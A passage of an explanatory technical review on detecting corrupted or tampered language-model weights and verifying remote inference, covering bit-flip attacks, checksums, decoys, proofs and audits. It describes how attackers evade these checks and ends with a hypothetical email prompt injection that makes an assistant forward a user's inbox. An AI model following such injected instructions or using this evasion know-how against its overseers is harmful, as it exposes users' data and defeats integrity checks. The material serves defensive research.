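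Exact comparison mattered for these results. When Zhou and colleagues stopped controlling randomness and instead ignored differences of up to 0.001, OpGuard identified the same operation as before in only 7 of the 20 cases. With a tolerance of 0.00001, it did so in 10. When they monitored only 40 hand-picked places, it identified the same operation in only 2. Four of the bugs stopped appearing when the monitoring method made the GPUs wait for each other.

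Exact comparison also picks up differences that don't matter, such as unused numbers at the end of an array. Engineers typically found two to ten of these when they first used OpGuard with a new model, and they had to add a rule to ignore each one. After that, the 20 investigations produced no false alarms.

The usual version of OpGuard adds about 25% to 45% to the running time, so engineers use it after a failure rather than continuously. A lighter version checks only the data that GPUs exchange and adds about 1%. It has found 21 faulty machines that had passed the manufacturers' tests. These may overlap with the faulty GPUs that SDCHunter and AEGIS found, since ByteDance uses all three systems.

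Replaying a job on fewer machines can leave out the one that caused the problem. In one case, a failure occurred on 1,024 machines but not in a replay on 512, because the faulty machine was in the other half. A clean result from a smaller replay therefore doesn't prove that the original hardware was healthy.

For models that calculate with whole numbers, checksums can locate some errors without a second run. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes a system called SProbe that reports the GPU, the layer, the row and column of the wrong entry, and the size of the error. The size shows which bits flipped. SProbe needs no threshold, but a fault in the checking calculation can cause a false alarm.

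### Finding a changed weight with a clean model

Replicas that load the same damaged file share its corrupted weights, so comparing them with each other won't reveal the damage. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) proposes one method for locating the damage when a clean copy of the model is available and another for when it isn't.

With a clean copy, BitFlipScope gives both models the same text and compares their residual streams after each block (one layer of the transformer). The difference after block ℓ is

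d(ℓ) = 1 − cos(h_clean, h_faulty).

Here h_clean and h_faulty are the vectors in the two models, and the cosine measures how closely their directions match. If the vectors point in the same direction, the cosine is 1 and the difference is 0. Rounding can cause small differences even between two clean models, so BitFlipScope measures these first and sets its threshold at their 99.9th percentile. The first block whose difference exceeds the threshold is the likely location of the fault.

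BitFlipScope then compares the calculations inside that block. In one test, the residual streams had a cosine similarity of 0.81 after the damaged block, but the output of the damaged matrix had a similarity of only 0.38. The damage looked smaller in the residual stream because the rest of the stream was still mostly correct. Finally, the software compares hashes of the weight matrices in the suspicious part of the block, and compares individual weights only in a matrix whose hash differs. This reveals the changed weight and the flipped bit.

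Karamat and colleagues tested BitFlipScope on versions of Llama with 3 billion and 8 billion weights. They flipped bits in attention and neuron matrices in four blocks of each model, and BitFlipScope located the fault every time.

They calculate that, for a model with 16 blocks, this takes about 17 million comparisons instead of 1.9 billion. But they count hashing a whole matrix as a single comparison and leave out the work of running both models. If the owner has stored a hash of every clean matrix, checking those hashes would find the damaged matrix without running either model. Comparing activations is more useful when there are no stored hashes and reading the entire clean copy would be slow.

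### Finding a damaged block without a clean model

Without a clean copy, BitFlipScope changes how much each block contributes and observes what happens to the loss. A block normally adds its result F(h) to the residual stream h. BitFlipScope multiplies this result by a number α, so the new residual stream is

h + αF(h).

With α = 1, the block works as usual. With α = 0.6, it contributes 40% less, and with α = 1.4, 40% more. If the block is healthy, these changes should affect the model's answers fairly little. If it is damaged, increasing its contribution should make the answers worse and reducing it should make them better.

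For each block ℓ, the software adds up the changes in the loss to get the block sensitivity score:

BSS(ℓ) = Σ |Loss(ℓ, α) − Loss_base|

The sum covers eight values of α: 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4. Loss_base is the loss when every block works as usual. The score is 0.08 if each value of α changes the loss by 0.01, and 1.6 if each changes it by 0.2.

BitFlipScope then compares each score with those of the other blocks:

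z(ℓ) = (BSS(ℓ) − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The MAD, or median absolute deviation, measures how far a typical score is from the median. Suppose five blocks have scores of 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.12 and 1.60. The median is 0.10 and the MAD is 0.02, so the last block has a z of about 51. Karamat and colleagues treat a block as damaged if its z is above 6. As in TrainSDC's comparison of workers, one extreme value barely moves the median. It barely moves the MAD either. If BitFlipScope finds a damaged block, it switches off that block's contribution and recalculates the scores to check for another.

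The other blocks therefore serve as the reference in place of the clean model. The method also needs test questions with known answers to calculate the loss. Karamat and colleagues used 256 questions from MMLU, though 64 were enough to rank the damaged block first in their tests on the smaller model.

BitFlipScope found the right block in all eight single-fault tests, which covered four blocks of the 3-billion-weight model and four blocks of the 8-billion-weight model. It also found both damaged blocks in two further tests on the smaller model. On a clean copy of that model, no block had a z above 3, so there were no false alarms.

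These results are promising, but eight single-fault tests are too few to establish how reliable the method is. A method that worked 70% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. Karamat and colleagues also chose highly damaging bits, and the flips reduced accuracy from 61% to 3.2% in the smaller model and from 69% to 3.9% in the larger one. Most random flips do far less harm, as Huang and colleagues found, so their effect on the loss would be harder to distinguish from normal differences between blocks.

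The score also ignores whether the loss rises or falls, so an important healthy block could also score high if weakening it makes the loss rise sharply. Weakening a damaged block should make the loss fall, so the direction of each change might help tell the two apart.

Working without a clean model makes both the search and the repair less precise:

| | With a clean model | Without a clean model |
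|---|---|---|
| What the search finds | The block, matrix, weight and bit | Only the block |
| What it needs | A clean copy and some text | Questions with known answers |
| How to repair the model | Restore the original weights | Switch off the damaged block |
| Accuracy of the smaller model after repair | 61%, as before the fault | 51% |
| Accuracy of the larger model after repair | 69%, as before the fault | 56% |

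Switching off a block works as well as it does because neighbouring blocks in large models often do similar work. But it also removes everything useful the block did, which helps explain why accuracy stays 10 to 13 percentage points below the original.

A deliberate change may not affect the loss on ordinary questions. Someone who adds a backdoor would normally try to keep the model's other answers the same, which would leave little for the sensitivity score to detect. Comparing the weights with the original file would still reveal the change.

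## Can the same checks catch weights that someone has altered?

If all random hardware errors are equally likely, a check that covers 99% of the possible errors will catch about 99% of those that occur. But an attacker who knows how the check works can look for a change in the remaining 1%. For example, they could flip two bits in the same position to get past the odd-or-even fingerprints in AEGIS and OpGuard.

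### How someone can alter a running model

A running model keeps its weights in memory chips, which store bits as electric charges. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses parts of the memory so often that bits in neighbouring parts flip. The program doesn't need permission to change the weights, but it must run on the same machine, such as a cloud server that several customers share.

Flipping a few bits can be enough to attack a model, as the single-bit failures described earlier suggest. In *LM-Fix*, Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues (2025) cite attacks that bypassed a language model's safety training with 5 to 25 flips. Liu and Chen cite one that inserted a backdoor with a single flip. Error-correcting memory makes such attacks harder, but researchers have found ways around it.

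### Why a plain sum is not enough

Suppose the software protects four 8-bit weights, 5, −9, 20 and 12, by storing their sum, 28. An attacker flips the top bits of the first two, changing 5 to −123 and −9 to 119. The sum is still 28, because one weight fell by 128 and the other rose by 128.

*RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) uses a secret key to choose which weights to negate before adding them up. If the key negates the second and third weights, the original sum is 5 + 9 − 20 + 12 = 6. After the attack it is −123 − 119 − 20 + 12 = −250, so the check detects the change. The two changes would still cancel if the key gave both weights the same sign, which happens half the time.

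RADAR also keeps secret which weights it adds together. If the two altered weights are in different groups, both groups' sums change. With 100 equally likely groups and random signs, the attacker's pair would escape detection only about once in 200 attempts. RADAR's actual secrecy is weaker, because it groups weights at regular intervals and its key has only 16 bits per layer.

Secret multipliers make it much harder for an attacker to change weights undetected. Suppose the software multiplies each weight by its own secret random number from 0 to p − 1, where p is a large prime, then adds the products and stores the remainder after dividing by p. If the attacker changes two weights by d₁ and d₂, and their multipliers are r₁ and r₂, the check misses the change only if d₁r₁ + d₂r₂ is a multiple of p. For any value of r₁, only one of the p possible values of r₂ makes this true, so the chance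 of a miss is 1/p, or about 1 in 2 billion when p is around 2 billion.

The attacker must not know the multipliers when choosing the changes. The defender can either keep them secret permanently or draw new ones for every check, but with new ones the software needs a clean copy of the weights to compute the new expected result.

RADAR stores only two bits per group of weights, which mainly protect the top bit of each weight. Li and colleagues chose this design because the best-known attack at the time flipped the top bit in 91% to 100% of cases. In their tests on ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, flipping ten bits reduced accuracy from 70% to 0.2%. RADAR detected 9.6 of the ten flips on average. It then set every weight in the affected groups to zero, which raised accuracy to 66% with groups of 128 weights and 61% with groups of 512.

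In a simulation, this added less than 1% to the running time. When Liu and Chen implemented RADAR for language models on a GPU, it added 2% to 5% to the time for processing a prompt, but more than doubled the time for generating each token in the two largest models they timed. Generating a token involves little arithmetic for each weight, so checking the weights adds proportionally more time.

### Hashing the weights

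A cryptographic hash can detect a change to any bit of the weights without a secret, because nobody knows a practical way to produce a different file with the same hash.

*SilentStriker* (2025) describes an attack that makes a model's answers wrong but keeps them fluent. The paper says that scanning billions of weights takes too much computation to be practical, but that depends on how often the software scans them. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights takes up 16 gigabytes, so hashing the weights at 4 gigabytes per second would take four seconds. An operator could do this once an hour, but not for every token.

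A hash of the weights doesn't cover the vectors in the KV cache. Servers often reuse these vectors for other requests that begin with the same text, so one flipped bit can affect many users. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes hashing each block of the cache when it is complete and checking the hash before reuse. It argues that a fast, non-cryptographic hash is enough because an attack changes only a few bits. This is reasonable for random flips, but attackers who can choose the bits may find a combination that leaves a simple hash unchanged, so a keyed hash would be safer.

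### Correcting the changes with a secret code

An error-correcting code stores extra bits that let software repair a limited number of errors in each block of weights. An attacker can defeat it by putting more errors in one block than the code can repair. Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, make this harder by using a secret key to decide which weights share a block.

SANAI measures which layers are most sensitive to errors, then protects only the highest bits of their weights. It stores the extra bits this protection needs in the lowest bits of less sensitive weights, so the model takes up no more memory.

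In one test, Rahaman and colleagues flipped 500 bits in ResNet-18. Their code can correct four errors per block. When neighbouring weights shared a block, 22 blocks had more than four errors, and accuracy on a set of small images fell to 10%. With the secret arrangement, the same flips put at most three errors in any block, and accuracy was 95%. The secret arrangement restored nearly normal accuracy in five of six such tests. In the sixth, the flips outside the protected 10% of the weights were enough to ruin the model.

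For language models, Rahaman and colleagues use blocks of 12 weights and a code that can correct 12 errors per block. Each weight has one sign bit, so an attacker who flips only sign bits can put at most 12 errors in a block. This guarantee doesn't depend on the key. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, about 1.2 million sign flips reduced MMLU accuracy from 71% to 24%, and the code restored it to 71%.

To overload a block, an attacker has to change at least two bits in the same weight. In a small language model with a public arrangement, about 600 well-placed errors of this kind did as much damage as 26 bit flips in the unprotected model. With the secret arrangement, the code corrected even 1,300 errors. An attacker who had the key could still overload blocks.

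The method also depends on protecting the right layers. When Rahaman and colleagues chose layers by the size of their weights, they missed the small attention matrices that attackers target, and the model collapsed as if it had no protection.

They also designed a circuit that checks weights as the chip loads them, which adds 0.41% to the chip's area. The circuit only reports errors, and software repairs them. A version that corrected errors itself silently introduced new ones in 44% to 47% of the blocks that had more errors than the code could handle.

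### Decoy neurons

If an attacker looks for the weights that would do the most damage if altered, the defender can create such weights and monitor them. *NeuroPots* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2023) does this by multiplying a neuron's output by a number γ and dividing its outgoing weights by γ. Suppose a neuron sends 3 through a weight of 10, contributing 30 to the next neuron. With γ = 2, it sends 6 through a weight of 5, which is still 30. But adding 100 to the weight now raises the contribution by 600 instead of 300, so the decoy looks like a better target than its neighbours.

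The software checks only the decoys' weights, using sums, and replaces any altered weights from a clean copy. Liu and colleagues tested this on six networks for recognising images or speech, with 50 attacks of each type on each. NeuroPots detected every attack. After ordinary attacks, it brought accuracy back to within 3 percentage points of the original in 85–90% of cases on average. That range fell to 75–82% against attackers who knew about decoys but not where they were. The checks added 1–10% to the running time, and the decoys lowered accuracy by up to 2 percentage points.

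This works only against someone who is looking for the most damaging weights. In one network, the decoys made up about 0.5% of the weights, so a random flip would almost always miss them. The checks are plain sums, so an attacker who found the decoys could try two changes that cancel out, or could avoid the decoys. To counter an attacker who avoids them, Liu and colleagues also made other sensitive neurons less sensitive. In a small network, this increased the number of flips the attacker needed from 14 to 243.

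An older method, *Concurrent weight encoding-based detection for bit-flip attack on neural network accelerators* (2020), monitors naturally sensitive weights. As Karamat and colleagues describe it, the software uses a secret key to encode these weights in binary and compares the result with a stored code. Liu and colleagues found that this method detected fewer attacks than NeuroPots and took much longer. The natural weights an attacker chooses depend on the attacker's data, so they are harder to predict than decoys.

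### A test input with a known output

LM-Fix checks the model as a whole. It runs a fixed piece of text through the model, records the numbers that the last layer produces for the next token, and raises an alarm if they differ at all from the numbers stored when the model was installed.

Tahmasivand and colleagues tested ten language models, flipping one random bit at a time, 500,000 times per model:

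| Length of the test text | Flips detected | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 8% to 48% | 0.3% to 0.7% |
| 200 tokens | 91% to 99.8% | 1% to 7.7% |
| 1,000 tokens | 97% to 99.9% | 3.5% to 29% |

Longer texts probably work better because they make more of the weights affect the final numbers. Most of the missed flips were in the lowest bits and hardly changed how well the model predicted text.

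To repair the model, LM-Fix compares the outputs of individual layers with stored ones to find the rows and columns that contain wrong weights. It then solves equations to recover the original values, treating the bits of each weight as a whole number to avoid rounding errors. The method can restore up to 50 weights per layer and needs extra memory equal to 2% to 5% of the model. It was over 100 times faster than reloading the model.

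LM-Fix also detected every attempt in tests with two published attacks on one model, but those attacks weren't designed to evade it. Karamat and colleagues object that a single fixed text may leave some weights unused, which an attacker could exploit. Choosing at random from many secret texts would make this harder.

Tahmasivand and colleagues suggest running the test alongside users' requests, but batching causes rounding differences. Because the comparison is exact, a model with intact weights could fail the test unless the software prevents these differences.

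### Reducing the influence of each weight

Rotated Robustness, Liu and Chen's defence, doesn't detect anything. It makes individual changes less harmful by spreading out the unusually large activations that amplify them. A layer computes XW, where X contains the activations and W the weights. Liu and Chen replace this with

(XQ)(QᵀW),

where Q is a rotation, so that QQᵀ is the identity matrix and the result stays the same apart from rounding. For example, Q can turn the activations (8, 0) into about (5.7, 5.7). An error of 1 in the first weight would originally have changed the output by 8, but an error of 1 in either of the new weights changes it by only 5.7. Spread over 4,096 numbers, an activation of 8 becomes 0.125.

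Liu and Chen tested eight language models against an attack that repeatedly searches for the most damaging bit to flip. Without protection, 2 to 18 flips ruined each model. With the rotation, six models survived 100 flips, and the other two lasted until the 79th and 99th flip. The rotation added 5% to 14% to the time for processing a prompt and 0.5% to 10% to the time for generating a token.

They also took three single-bit failures and calculated how many bits an attacker with full knowledge of the defence would have to change to reproduce them. The rotated models required between 1,906 and 12,197 bit changes. RADAR required two, because an attacker who knows the key can add a compensating change. These figures apply only to reproducing those failures, and a different attack on a rotated model might need fewer changes.

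Like other forms of masking, the rotation can hide a growing number of errors, so it works best alongside a check that reports them. It also leaves some numbers unprotected, including those used in normalization.

### Who checks the checker?

Every defence depends on something that the attacker can't reach:

| Defence | What the attacker must not know | What the attacker must not change |
|---|---|---|
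| Cryptographic hash | Nothing | The stored hash |
| RADAR | The key and the grouping | The stored signatures |
| SANAI | The key | The checker and the key |
| NeuroPots | Which neurons are decoys | The detector and the clean copies |
| LM-Fix | Preferably the test text | The stored outputs and repair data |
| Rotated Robustness | Nothing | The settings of the rotation |

If the hash is in the same memory as the weights, someone who has broken into the server can alter the weights and store a new hash. The developer can prevent this by digitally signing the original hash with a private key that never reaches the server, so the attacker can't sign a new one.

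But the attacker could change the program that verifies the signature so that it always reports success. Flipped bits can alter programs as well as weights. *BitShield: Defending Against Bit-Flip Attacks on DNN Executables* (2025) describes attacks on models compiled into standalone programs, and finds that earlier defences don't protect these models.

A second checker could monitor the first, but it would need protection too, so designers have to trust some component. Schneider's single voter raises the same problem. Li and colleagues put the signatures in memory on the processor chip, which they assume Rowhammer can't affect. Liu and colleagues suggest a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that other programs can't read or change. *Crossfire* (2025), a later defence that combines decoys with hashes, also assumes that the attacker can't reach its hashes and original decoy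 weights.

### What happens between two checks

A check finds a change only after it has happened. If a server answers ten requests per second and checks its weights every ten minutes, an altered model will give about 3,000 answers on average, and up to 6,000, before the next check.

Tahmasivand and colleagues think occasional checks can be enough because Rowhammer is slow. They cite an experiment on GPU memory that took about 30 hours per memory bank to produce a useful bit flip. But Liu and colleagues cite an attack on ordinary computer memory that ruined an image-recognition network in 66 seconds. Li and colleagues warn that attackers can time their changes to avoid regular checks, so RADAR checks weights whenever the processor loads them.

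LM-Fix can instead run its test after the model has written an answer but before the user receives it. This catches most changes that are still present. It would miss a temporary change that had already disappeared. It would also miss a flip in the user's part of the KV cache, since the test text has its own keys and values.

Checking a random part of the weights each time takes less computation than checking them all, and leaves no part that an attacker can safely alter. If each check covers a random 1% of the groups, a lasting change in one group has a 99% chance of being missed by the first check, but only about a 0.7% chance of being missed by all of the first 500. Repeating a fixed test doesn't improve the odds of detection, because a change that passes once will pass every time.

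### If the model was already malicious

All these checks compare the model with an earlier version of itself. If someone adds a backdoor during training and the developer then hashes and signs the finished file, the hash on every server will match, because the weights are the ones the developer released. LM-Fix would store the backdoored model's output as the correct one, and SANAI would repair any bit flip that damaged the backdoor in a protected layer.

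Karamat and colleagues note that the saved files operators use to restore a model may also contain errors. A hash computed after an error occurred would match the damaged file, so checking the hash would not detect the error.

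## Can an outsider verify that a remote model ran the right computation?

Most of the checks so far require access to the machines that run the model. A customer using a remote model sees only the text it returns. A dishonest provider could save money by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. This kind of compression, called quantization, can make the answers worse.

### Signed logs and witnesses

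Networks whose machines belong to different owners have a similar problem. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, describe a system that finds machines with Byzantine faults and produces evidence against them. It works in four steps:

1. Every machine logs the messages it sends and receives. Each entry has a hash that also depends on the previous entry's hash, so changing an old entry changes all the later hashes.
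2. When two machines exchange a message, each gives the other a signed copy of its latest hash. This commits both of them to everything in their logs up to that point.
3. Other machines, called witnesses, collect these signed hashes and regularly ask for the log itself.
4. A witness replays the logged inputs through a correct copy of the program. If the outputs differ from those in the log, the machine is faulty, and anyone can check the signed evidence.

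The signed hashes also expose a machine that keeps two logs. Suppose a server has 10 units of storage to lend but promises 8 to one customer and 5 to another. It keeps a separate log for each customer, and each log looks correct on its own. But the witnesses receive signed hashes from both customers, and no single log can contain both customers' hashes.

This requires only one honest witness per machine, because one witness can produce the evidence. If a tenth of 1,000 machines are faulty and each machine has nine random witnesses, the chance that even one machine has only faulty witnesses is about one in a million.

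PeerReview only marks a machine that doesn't answer as suspected, and withdraws the suspicion if it answers later.

### Faults that leave no evidence

*The Fault Detection Problem*, a theoretical paper by Haeberlen and Kuznetsov, divides all possible faults into four classes. A detector can handle the first two. These are commission faults, in which a machine sends something a correct machine wouldn't, and omission faults, in which it fails to send something it should. In the third class, the correct machines can detect that something is wrong but can't determine whether the suspected machines are involved. In the fourth, they can't detect that anything is wrong.

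In one of the paper's examples, machines F and H should each send machine D a number from 1 to 10, and D should send the sum to K. If K receives 23, at least one of F, H and D must be faulty, but K can't determine which.

Now suppose that F and D are both faulty. F sends 15, which isn't allowed, H sends 6, and D reports a sum of 11. The two honest machines, H and K, receive the same messages as they would if F had sent 5 and D had added correctly. So any detector that relies on messages and accuses F or D in the first case would also accuse them in the second, when they are innocent.

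Haeberlen and colleagues consider such faults unimportant in practice, because the honest machines receive only messages that correct machines could have sent. This is less reassuring when confidentiality matters, because a provider could secretly copy its customers' prompts and still give all of them the right answers.

### Treating a model provider as the suspect

In this scheme, the provider is the machine under audit and its answers are the messages. The log contains the prompt, the settings and the answer. A witness is anyone who can run the same model. A wrong token counts as a commission fault and a missing answer as an omission fault. If a compressed model produces the same text as the full one, a witness can't detect the substitution from the text.

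PeerReview is hard to apply to remote models because it requires programs to be deterministic, and rounding can make correctly run copies of a model produce different text. It also requires a correct copy of the program, and many companies don't publish their models' weights.

### Comparing tokens with a trusted run

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, solve the first problem for models with public weights. Their method uses the way many servers choose the next token. The model gives every possible token i a score ℓᵢ, called a logit. The server adds random noise gᵢ and picks the token with the highest total:

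zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. A random number generator produces the noise, and anyone who starts the same generator with the same number, called the seed, gets the same noise. If the customer and the provider share a seed, rounding is almost the only thing that can make an honest provider's choice differ from the customer's calculation.

Suppose T is 1 and the customer's trusted copy gives "know" a logit of 5.0 and "have" a logit of 4.8. The noise is 0.3 for "know" and 0.6 for "have", so the totals are 5.3 and 5.4, and the copy selects "have". If the provider returned "know", the divergence score is 5.4 − 5.3 = 0.1, which rounding might explain. If the provider returned a token with a total of 1.2, the score is 4.2, which is much harder to explain by rounding. A matching token scores zero. The customer caps very high scores, averages the scores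 over many tokens, and compares the average with those from honest runs on various GPUs.

The trusted copy processes the provider's finished text in one pass and checks each token in the context of the provider's earlier ones, so one rounding difference doesn't invalidate the rest of the comparison. This is typically three to five times as fast as generating the text.

Karvonen and colleagues measure detection by the AUC, which is the chance that a random batch of tokens from a cheating provider scores higher than one from an honest provider. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. They also report a stricter version that counts only thresholds with a false positive rate below 1%. These are the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models:

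| Tokens checked | 4-bit weights, AUC | 4-bit weights, strict AUC | 8-bit KV cache, strict AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.792 | 0.537 |
| 300 | 0.9993 | 0.977 | 0.587 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

About 300 tokens, the length of one long answer, are usually enough to detect 4-bit weights, but someone who wants very few false accusations needs to check more. Smaller changes are harder to detect. On the strict measure, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 could not be detected even with 10,000 tokens, unless the provider and the customer used the same type of GPU and software.

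Sharing the seed also makes cheating harder. A simpler test measures how probable the provider's tokens are on average, but a provider can pass it by running a compressed model and adjusting the temperature until the average looks right. After this adjustment, the simpler test did barely better than chance, while DiFR still detected the compressed model.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B, setting the temperature to zero to remove the noise and the need for a seed. Groq and Silicon Flow had scores consistent with the number formats they advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more, though not necessarily because they were cheating. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of their divergence. A dishonest provider could run the full model only for requests at temperature zero, so checking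 ordinary requests requires a seed.

### Fingerprints of activations

When the provider and the trusted copy choose the same token, the match gives little information about how the provider calculated it. Activations contain more information, so a second method from Karvonen and colleagues compares those. The provider multiplies an activation vector by a random matrix that both sides know, which reduces thousands of numbers to a few. The customer does the same with the trusted copy's activation vector and measures the distance between the two results. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, this method detected 4-bit weights with an AUC of 0.9997 from two tokens.

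However, a matching fingerprint shows only that the right model could have processed the text. A provider could have a cheap model write the answer, then run the right model over the finished text to obtain valid fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this would cost as much as generating the answer with the right model. But they also estimate that processing finished text is several times as fast as generating it, so the provider might still save money.

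### Committing before the check

If providers knew which activations a customer would check, they could calculate only those correctly. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) prevents this in a network where strangers rent out their GPUs. The GPU that generates an answer publishes a hash that depends on its activations. Randomly chosen verifiers then recalculate the activations and publish their own hashes. The system chooses the positions whose values everyone must reveal only after all these hashes are published.

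If 10% of the values are wrong, checking 44 random positions finds at least one wrong value about 99% of the time. The same procedure catches lazy verifiers, who might otherwise approve every answer without checking it.

The comparison has to allow for rounding. In one test with a 7-billion-weight model, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple computer produced 1,240 identical values out of 3,584. When the GPU ran a compressed version of the model, only 29 values were identical.

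Wang and colleagues put the overhead of verification at about 1% of inference. Their timings are 33 milliseconds for verification and 1,278 for inference, which is closer to 3%. The share could be much larger on a busy server, because generating many answers together uses the GPU more efficiently. Karvonen and colleagues' estimate implies a share of 20% to 33% for each verifier.

VeriLLM also assumes that most verifiers in the whole network are honest. A small group of verifiers may still have a dishonest majority. If 30% of a large network is dishonest, this happens in about 22% of random groups of three. If such a group rejects an honest GPU owner's answer, the owner can appeal to a larger group. But an owner has no reason to appeal when a dishonest group approves a wrong answer, so VeriLLM relies on an honest verifier to submit a cryptographic proof of the error.

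### Checking activations without a GPU

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work for the customer, who needs the model's weights but no GPU. The provider treats its activations as values of a polynomial and commits to the polynomial. For example, if the activations at positions 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 5 and 7, the polynomial is f(X) = 2X + 1. To prove that the second activation is 5, the provider divides f(X) − 5 by X − 2. The result is 2 with no remainder, whereas any other claimed value would leave a remainder.

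The customer can check this division without seeing the whole polynomial by testing it at a secret point hidden in the system's public settings. Anyone who knew the secret point could forge proofs, so someone trustworthy has to create the settings and delete the secret. The real system uses polynomials with several variables and does the same kind of division for one variable at a time.

A provider could commit to the activations of a cheaper model, so the customer selects some entries, asks for the numbers that went into them, and recalculates the entries from those numbers and the weights. On LLaMA2-13B, the provider's extra work took 0.97% of the inference time and the customer's check took 0.12%. The method detected 96% of the attacks that Baser and colleagues tried, compared with 83% for TOPLOC, an earlier fingerprint method whose verifier needs a large GPU.

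Detection also depends on which layers the customer checks. If the customer always checked the most influential layers, a provider who knew this could tamper with the others and escape detection every time, though only 4% of these attacks changed the output. When the customer chose layers at random, 20% of attacks escaped, but 11% both escaped and changed the output. Mixing the two strategies gave results in between. Baser and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prove the whole inference correct.

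### Proofs that keep the weights secret

A company with secret weights can't let customers check its results by redoing any of the calculation, but it could supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. This gives the strongest guarantee, but producing the proofs takes a lot of computation. In Baser and colleagues' comparison, zkLLM, a system from 2024, needed 803 seconds to prove an inference that took about 10 seconds. Such systems also typically require the model to calculate with whole numbers, which is inefficient on modern GPUs.

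*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation spent on proofs by requiring them for only a few answers. The company publishes a hash of its full-precision weights and commits to the logits behind every answer. An auditor poses as an ordinary customer, waits for the answer, and then asks for a proof. The company must prove how far its logits were from those of the full-precision model.

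Rounding in an honest run rarely makes a large difference. In an honest 16-bit run of LLaMA3-70B, next-token probabilities differed by more than 0.1 (in total variation distance) at 0.017% of positions. The share rose to 1.7% with 8-bit numbers and 11% when the much smaller LLaMA3-8B replaced the model. IMMACULATE flags an answer if it contains too many large differences.

Recording the logits reduced the server's speed by 1% or less. The proofs ran in a trusted execution environment on an ordinary processor and took 400 to 900 times as long as the original inference, so the company can prove only a tiny share of its answers. Someone who uses this version also has to trust the processor's maker. The published hash commits the company to one set of weights but doesn't show how good that model is, so a company that committed to a weak model from the start would pass every audit.

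| Method | Extra work for the provider | What the checker needs | What the checker must trust | What passing shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiFR, comparing tokens | None | Weights, GPU and seed | Its own copy of the model | The text probably came from this model and seed |
| Activation fingerprints | A few bytes per token | Weights and GPU | Its own copy of the model | The right model could have processed the text |
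| VeriLLM | Recording and committing to activations | Verifiers with weights and GPUs | Most verifiers in the network | The activations match to within rounding |
| TensorCommitments | About 1% | Weights, but no GPU | Whoever created the settings | The sampled entries are correct to within a tolerance |
| IMMACULATE | Up to 1%, plus slow proofs for a few answers | Proofs | The protected processor | The company probably isn't cheating on a large scale |
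| zkLLM | About 80 times the inference time | A proof | The cryptography | The whole calculation is correct |

### How many answers to audit

If a provider cheats on 1% of requests and an auditor checks 500 at random, the chance that all 500 answers are honest is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The auditor therefore has about a 99.3% chance of checking at least one dishonest answer, whether the provider answers a million requests a day or a billion.

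The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every dishonest answer it checks. If it recognises only a share d, the chance of catching the provider is

1 − (1 − 0.01·d)⁵⁰⁰.

In Guo and colleagues' tests of models running with 8-bit numbers, d ranged from 1.3% to 10.3%, depending on the model and the questions. At these values, 500 audits have only a 6% to 40% chance of catching the provider. When d is 1.3%, a 99.3% chance would require about 39,000 audits.

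Guo and colleagues propose about 3,000 audits a day. They estimate that fewer than one honest answer in 100,000 triggers an alarm, but because so many audits could still produce false alarms, they would accuse a provider only after at least four alarms in one day. If the provider cheats on 10% of requests and the auditor recognises 1% of dishonest answers, this threshold is reached on about 35% of days, so the provider is very unlikely to escape for a month. If it cheats on only 1% of requests, the threshold is reached on about 0.03% of days. Guo and colleagues accept this limit because they assume that a provider must cheat often to save much money.

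That assumption doesn't cover a provider who wants to harm a particular customer. A provider who falsifies one answer in a million would escape 500 audits more than 99.9% of the time, even if the auditor recognised every false answer it checked. Checking every answer before anyone acts on it would prevent this, but would take much more work.

### A correct computation can give a wrong answer

Audits and proofs check a provider's behaviour against a specification, so they cannot detect unwanted behaviour that the specification allows. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a storage-sharing network whose users choose how much space to contribute. Unless the rules set a minimum, someone who uses others' storage and contributes none will pass every audit.

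For a language model, the rule is to apply specified weights to a given prompt. If those weights produce the answer that Sydney is the capital of Australia, an honest provider will return "Sydney" with a valid proof, and a provider that corrected the answer to "Canberra" would be breaking the rule. Like a stored hash, a proof can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the weights when the company committed to them.

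A proof that a model ran the right computation doesn't show that its inputs were trustworthy. Haeberlen and colleagues point out that replaying a weather station's log can't show whether the station reported a light breeze as a gale, because the replay uses the same report. Similarly, if a model summarises a document that contains false claims or malicious instructions, the proof covers only what the model did with the document.

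A provider could add a safety filter to the specification and prove that it ran on every answer. But the filter may itself be a neural network, and a proof that it ran correctly wouldn't show that it made the right decision.

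## Can a backdoor or hijacking be detected when every operation is correct?

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise an email, and the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's inbox to a stranger. If the model follows the instruction, all the checks described so far will still pass, because the right weights were applied to the input. The row checksum holds for any activations, and a second copy of the model would follow the instruction too.

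A detector for hijacked runs therefore needs something else to compare them against. Researchers have tried recording the normal range of a model's activations and comparing the model with a second one that differs from it in a useful way.

### Recording how activations normally change

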